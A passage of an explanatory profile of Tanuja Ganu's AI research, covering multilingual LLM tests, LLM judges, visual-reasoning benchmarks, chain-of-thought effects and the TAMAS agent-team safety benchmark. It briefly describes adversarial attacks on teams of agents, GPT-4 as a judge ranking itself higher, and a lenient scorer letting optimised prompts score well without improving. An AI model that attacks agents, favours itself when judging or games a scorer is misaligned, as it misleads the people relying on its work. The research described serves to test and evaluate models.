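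Bali's part in VeLLM is unclear. Microsoft Research listed the project and an article on Shiksha copilot as further reading for a podcast interview with Bali about language technology, but did not say what Bali had contributed. Bali is not an author of the Karnataka study.

At the end of the panel, Ganu said researchers were only beginning to "scratch the surface". She wanted them to look at smaller language models, which are easier to run where infrastructure is poor, and ways to combine models of different sizes. She also called for working with communities to collect unwritten cultural knowledge, and for more cooperation between researchers, users and policymakers.

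Shiksha copilot already combined a large model with a small one, and the small one translated the lesson plans into Kannada, which needed so much correction. This is weak evidence against small models, because the team did not report how well a larger one would have translated the same plans. Both models also date from 2024, and newer ones may translate Kannada better.

Ganu does not seem to have made as full a public statement since then, but the 2025 study, which she co-wrote, went further on language. Dennison and colleagues warned that writing lessons in English and then translating them could favor English ways of organizing knowledge. They wanted Kannada speakers to create more original material, and teachers to share corrections so that everyone would benefit from each one. This would also ease the shortage of curators, although someone would still have to check the contributions.

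Ganu's Microsoft Research profile lists two projects alongside Shiksha copilot. Project Gecko, which covers India and Africa, is meant to produce "reusable deployment playbooks" (guides that other teams can follow). The profile gives no results for it. Rad-Phi4-Vision-CXR is a radiology model whose name suggests that it interprets chest X-rays and builds on Phi-4, one of Microsoft's small models. Ganu reports that it ranked first in the part of RexRank, a Stanford challenge, that tests answers to questions about medical images. She does not date the ranking, so another model may have overtaken it, and she does not mention any hospital that uses it.

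## What has Ganu's research on testing AI models found?

Two years before the Karnataka study of Shiksha copilot, Ganu and 11 co-authors measured how much worse LLMs did in other languages than in English. That paper and most of her later tests found serious weaknesses, but newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

### How much worse were LLMs outside English?

Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues (2023), in *MEGA*, tested LLMs on 16 datasets covering 70 languages. Their co-authors included Akshay Nambi, Kalika Bali and Sunayana Sitaram. The tasks included choosing the right ending for a story, answering questions about a passage and summarizing text. The models were GPT-4, two versions of GPT-3.5, and BLOOMZ, an open model trained on 46 languages. The team compared these with previous-generation models that had been fine-tuned (given extra training) for each task.

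One task was to decide whether a statement followed from another sentence, contradicted it or did neither. Guessing would score about 33 percent. GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 76.2 percent of the time in English but only 49.1 percent in Urdu. When the researchers machine-translated the Urdu into English first, the model's score rose only to 54 percent.

GPT-4 narrowed the gap but did not close it. In Burmese, it picked the right story ending 77.6 percent of the time, or 93.2 percent when the team translated the story into English first. On the sentence task, it averaged 75.4 percent across languages, compared with 88.8 percent for the best fine-tuned model.

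Tokenization may be part of the explanation. Before an LLM processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into pieces, or tokens. A common English word is often a single token. OpenAI's tokenizers produced about 10 tokens per word in Tamil and Malayalam, splitting the text almost into single bytes, the units in which computers store characters. The extra tokens make the models more expensive to use, since developers pay by the token, and take up more of the limited space a model has for its input. For one question-answering task, the team had to give the older GPT-3.5 model selected excerpts because the full passages didn't fit.

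On six tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse in languages that needed more tokens per word. But those languages also tend to have less training data, so the tokenizer may not be the cause. French and Japanese need similar numbers of tokens per word, yet the model scored 72.1 percent in French and 67 percent in Japanese at recognizing paraphrases, a gap that a better tokenizer alone would probably not have closed. OpenAI had not published the training data for GPT-3.5, so the team looked at its predecessor, GPT-3, which was trained on about 3.5 billion French tokens and 214 million Japanese ones.

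Another problem was that GPT-4 might have seen the test questions during training. The researchers asked it to fill in a standard description of each of 15 datasets, and it got eight fully right. This is only indirect evidence, because a model can describe a dataset without having memorized the answers. Ahuja and colleagues suggested that the true gap between English and other languages might be wider than they had measured. That follows only if leaked questions raised scores in the other languages more than in English, and it seems at least as likely that they raised the English scores more.

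The results were a useful warning to anyone building products in 2023, but they don't show how well a model would do a job such as planning a lesson. Many of the tasks needed only a label as the answer, so translating the question into English was enough. A teacher in Karnataka also needs the answer translated into Kannada, and most of the corrections to Shiksha copilot's plans were to that second translation. The datasets also included very few African or Indigenous American languages.

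Ganu returned to the problem in *Bridging the Language Gap* (2025), with Somnath Kumar, Nambi and five others. According to the abstract on the ACL Anthology page *Tanuja Ganu*, LLMs still performed poorly with low-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. The team's method picks the model, prompting strategy and search component separately for each question. In tests in 18 languages, this improved question answering by 10 to 15 percent without extensive fine-tuning. Some of the gap therefore came from how people used the models. Neither paper shows how large the gap is in the models of late 2026.

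### Can an LLM mark answers in Indian languages?

Tests in many languages need many speakers to mark the answers. Sitaram, who was one of the main contacts for MEGA, has studied whether an LLM can do the marking instead. A large example is *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024). Sitaram is one of its six authors, but Ganu is not.

Native speakers wrote 20 questions in each of 10 Indian languages, half of them on health and finance and half on local culture. One Telugu question asked why a woman's parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child. The team collected answers from 30 models, though not every model in every language. Workers at Karya, an Indian data company, chose the better of two answers or rated a single answer for language, quality and made-up claims. Three workers made each of the 30,000 judgments, for a total of about 90,000, and GPT-4 made the same 30,000.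 At roughly five minutes each, the workers' judgments add up to more than 7,000 hours, which makes an automatic judge appealing.

The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. When people chose between two answers, the score was 0.54 among themselves and 0.49 with GPT-4. When they rated single answers, it was 0.49 among themselves but 0.31 with GPT-4, falling to 0.24 with GPT-4 on the cultural questions.

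GPT-4 was also too lenient. When people had found made-up claims in both answers, it picked a winner 87 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the human judges. It also ranked itself 1.4 positions higher on average than people did.

An LLM judge like this could separate good models from bad ones, but it was a poor substitute for a Bengali speaker checking a particular answer. Watts and colleagues recommended using both LLM judges and human evaluators, much as Ganu wants an expert in the loop. Twenty questions per language are too few to show whether any of the models would be safe for uses such as health advice. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and a newer judge's ratings may match people's more often.

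### Do models see what is in a picture?

Ganu's own role is clearer in her work on images. Aditya Kanade is her only co-author on the benchmark *Do You See Me*, and she is the paper's contact.

Kanade and Ganu (2026), in *Do You See Me*, began with 150 picture puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 41 percent. The researchers read its correct solutions and found that it had misread the picture in 29 percent of them. With only about 18 such solutions, the exact percentage means little, but they show that a model can reach the right answer despite misreading the picture.

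They then wrote software that generated 2,612 questions about simple pictures, along with the pictures themselves. In one task, the model counts one kind of shape, such as triangles, among circles, stars and hexagons. The software can make this harder by adding shapes or letting them overlap. In an earlier version of the paper, Kanade and Ganu (2025) listed settings with up to seven kinds of shape and up to ten of each. People got about 90 percent of these counting questions right. GPT-4o got 23 percent, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 54 percent.

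Fifteen human volunteers averaged 95.8 percent over the whole benchmark. In the full results, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 56 percent on flat drawings and 53 percent on realistic 3D scenes, so the abstract's figure of below 50 percent for the top models is slightly too low.

The size of the gap depends partly on the test's design, because Kanade and Ganu set the difficulty range by looking for the point where GPT-4o began to fail. Easier pictures would have produced a smaller gap. For the same reason, users can't infer from the averages how often a model will misread an ordinary photograph or chart.

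People stayed accurate as the pictures got harder, while the models' accuracy fell almost to zero at the hardest difficulty levels. Good results in one setting did not carry over to another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked out the matching group of shapes in 91 percent of flat drawings but only 18 percent of 3D scenes, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options.

To see whether more training would help, Kanade and Ganu fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on about 67,000 new examples of the same kinds of task. Its score rose from 40.9 to 51.8 percent, a gain of about 11 percentage points that the abstract reports as "11%". They concluded that more data of this sort would not be enough. One small model is limited evidence for that conclusion, but they had another reason to suspect a deeper problem. Models of this type divide a picture into small patches, typically 14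 by 14 pixels, and accuracy dropped sharply when the shapes were about that size.

Ganu wrote a related benchmark, *Mind's Eye* (2026), with Rohit Sinha, Kanade and two others. It uses eight kinds of puzzle modeled on intelligence tests. People scored 80 percent, while the best models scored less than 50 percent.

### When does thinking in words make the answer worse?

Users often get better answers to math problems by asking a model to reason step by step before it answers, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Kanade and Ganu noticed that the technique could make answers worse on visual tasks that are hard to put into words, such as recognizing an incomplete shape. Kancheti, Kanade, Ganu and a fourth author (2026) studied the effect on a larger scale in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*.

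They gave 17 models multiple-choice questions from 13 existing benchmarks, such as which object is closer or what is to the left of what. Each model answered once directly and once after reasoning in words. Reasoning lowered accuracy by about three percentage points on average. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost nearly eight points on one set of questions about depth and distance but gained slightly on two of the other benchmarks.

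The team also tested eight models that other developers had built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained to reason about images. Seven did worse than the original model did when it answered directly. But two of those seven scored less than 0.2 points lower, so it is fairer to say that the extra training made no difference for them.

A test with blank pictures produced much larger effects. The researchers replaced every image with plain gray and added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was always correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76 percent of the time when answering directly but only 43 percent after reasoning in words. GThinker, one of the models trained to reason, chose it less than 6 percent of the time. Another, asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, described the cave entrance in detail and gave coordinates, although the image was blank.

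This matters more in real use than a three-point drop, because people do upload blurred or wrong images, and a model that invents a plausible scene gives them no sign of the problem. But the questions were all multiple choice, and Kancheti and colleagues accept that 13 benchmarks don't cover all of spatial reasoning. Their title is also broader than their results, since the scores of the five GPT models they tested, including GPT-5, changed by about a point or less, some up and some down.

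In November 2026, Chenhao Zhang of Huazhong University of Science and Technology looked into the cause in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, mostly by showing models pictures of two overlapping shapes and asking which was in front. Models go wrong when they write something false about the picture, because their answer then follows that sentence instead of the image.

To show this, Zhang kept a model's written reasoning but swapped in a picture with the shapes in the opposite order. On a scale where 100 means the answer always follows the picture, seven small open models scored between 2 and 9, compared with up to 77 when they answered directly. In about a quarter of the cases where reasoning had made a correct answer wrong, the model had written something true and then drawn the wrong conclusion from it. For example, it might write that F was in front of K and then deny that K was behind F.

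The newest closed models largely avoid the problem. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon usually relied on the picture when it contradicted what they had written. Three others, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, relied on their text, but Zhang had turned off their built-in reasoning. Even for those three, reasoning in words reduced accuracy little or not at all, because what they wrote was about as accurate as their direct answers.

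| Model | Test | Correct, answering directly | Correct, after reasoning in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Kancheti and colleagues, 13 benchmarks | 62.7% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5 | Kancheti and colleagues, 13 benchmarks | 69.7% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Zhang, overlapping shapes | 96.3% | 90.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Zhang, harder overlapping shapes | 85.2% | 84.7% |
| GPT-6-Astra | Zhang, harder overlapping shapes | 91.3% | 93.2% |
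| Gemini-4-Argon | Zhang, harder overlapping shapes | 96.7% | 96.9% |

So the finding by Kancheti and colleagues still holds for many open models, but not for the best closed ones. Even among open models, it depends on the type of question. On 767 questions about everyday images, none of the seven small models showed a clear overall change, because losses on depth questions roughly canceled out gains on others.

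Zhang's results also suggest that the best models' vision has improved. On the harder overlapping shapes, where guessing would score 50 percent, two of the better small open models scored only about 55 percent, while Gemini-4-Argon scored 97 percent. But judging which shape is in front is only one visual skill, and the newest models Kanade and Ganu tested were o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. Their benchmark may or may not still be hard for the models of late 2026.

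### Testing teams of agents and improving prompts

Ganu wrote *TAMAS* (2025), a safety benchmark for teams of AI agents, with Ishan Kavathekar, Hemang Jain, Ameya Rathod and Ponnurangam Kumaraguru. Developers increasingly divide a job among several agents that pass work to one another, but most earlier safety tests covered one agent at a time. A team may have weak points that a single agent lacks, such as the messages between its members.

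The benchmark has 300 scenarios in which someone tries to make a team misbehave, covering six types of attack in five fields of work. It also has 100 harmless tasks to check that teams don't stay safe just by refusing every request, and the overall score reflects both safety and usefulness. The researchers tested ten LLMs in three team arrangements and found the teams "highly susceptible" to attack.

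This is good evidence that developers should not assume a team is safe because its members are. It doesn't show how often attacks succeed against real products, because the researchers built their teams with two open-source toolkits, AutoGen and CrewAI, and a company might add its own filters, permissions and human checks. Attackers can also use methods other than the six tested, so a good score would be weaker evidence that a team is safe than a bad score would be that it is unsafe.

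Unlike the other projects, PromptWizard is a tool for getting better results from a model. Eshaan Agarwal, Ganu, Nambi and three others published it in 2025. A prompt's wording can change an LLM's score considerably, and finding good wording by hand is slow. In *MEGA*, the team chose each task's prompt by how well it worked in English, because tuning it separately for every language would have cost too much.

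PromptWizard automates the search for better prompts. It gets feedback on how well a prompt works, critiques the prompt's weaknesses, writes a revised version and repeats the cycle. It revises both the instructions and the worked examples that go with them, and it balances trying new ideas with refining prompts that already work well. The result is ordinary text that a person can read and edit.

According to the abstract on the *Tanuja Ganu* page, PromptWizard beat existing methods across 45 tasks, with fewer calls to the model and at lower cost. It also worked with smaller LLMs and little training data, which would suit low-budget projects like those Ganu ran at SCAI. But those 45 tasks came with a way to score the answers. A developer who wants better lesson plans in Kannada would first have to find a reliable way to score them. If an LLM did the scoring and was too lenient, PromptWizard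 could produce prompts that score well without improving the lesson plans.
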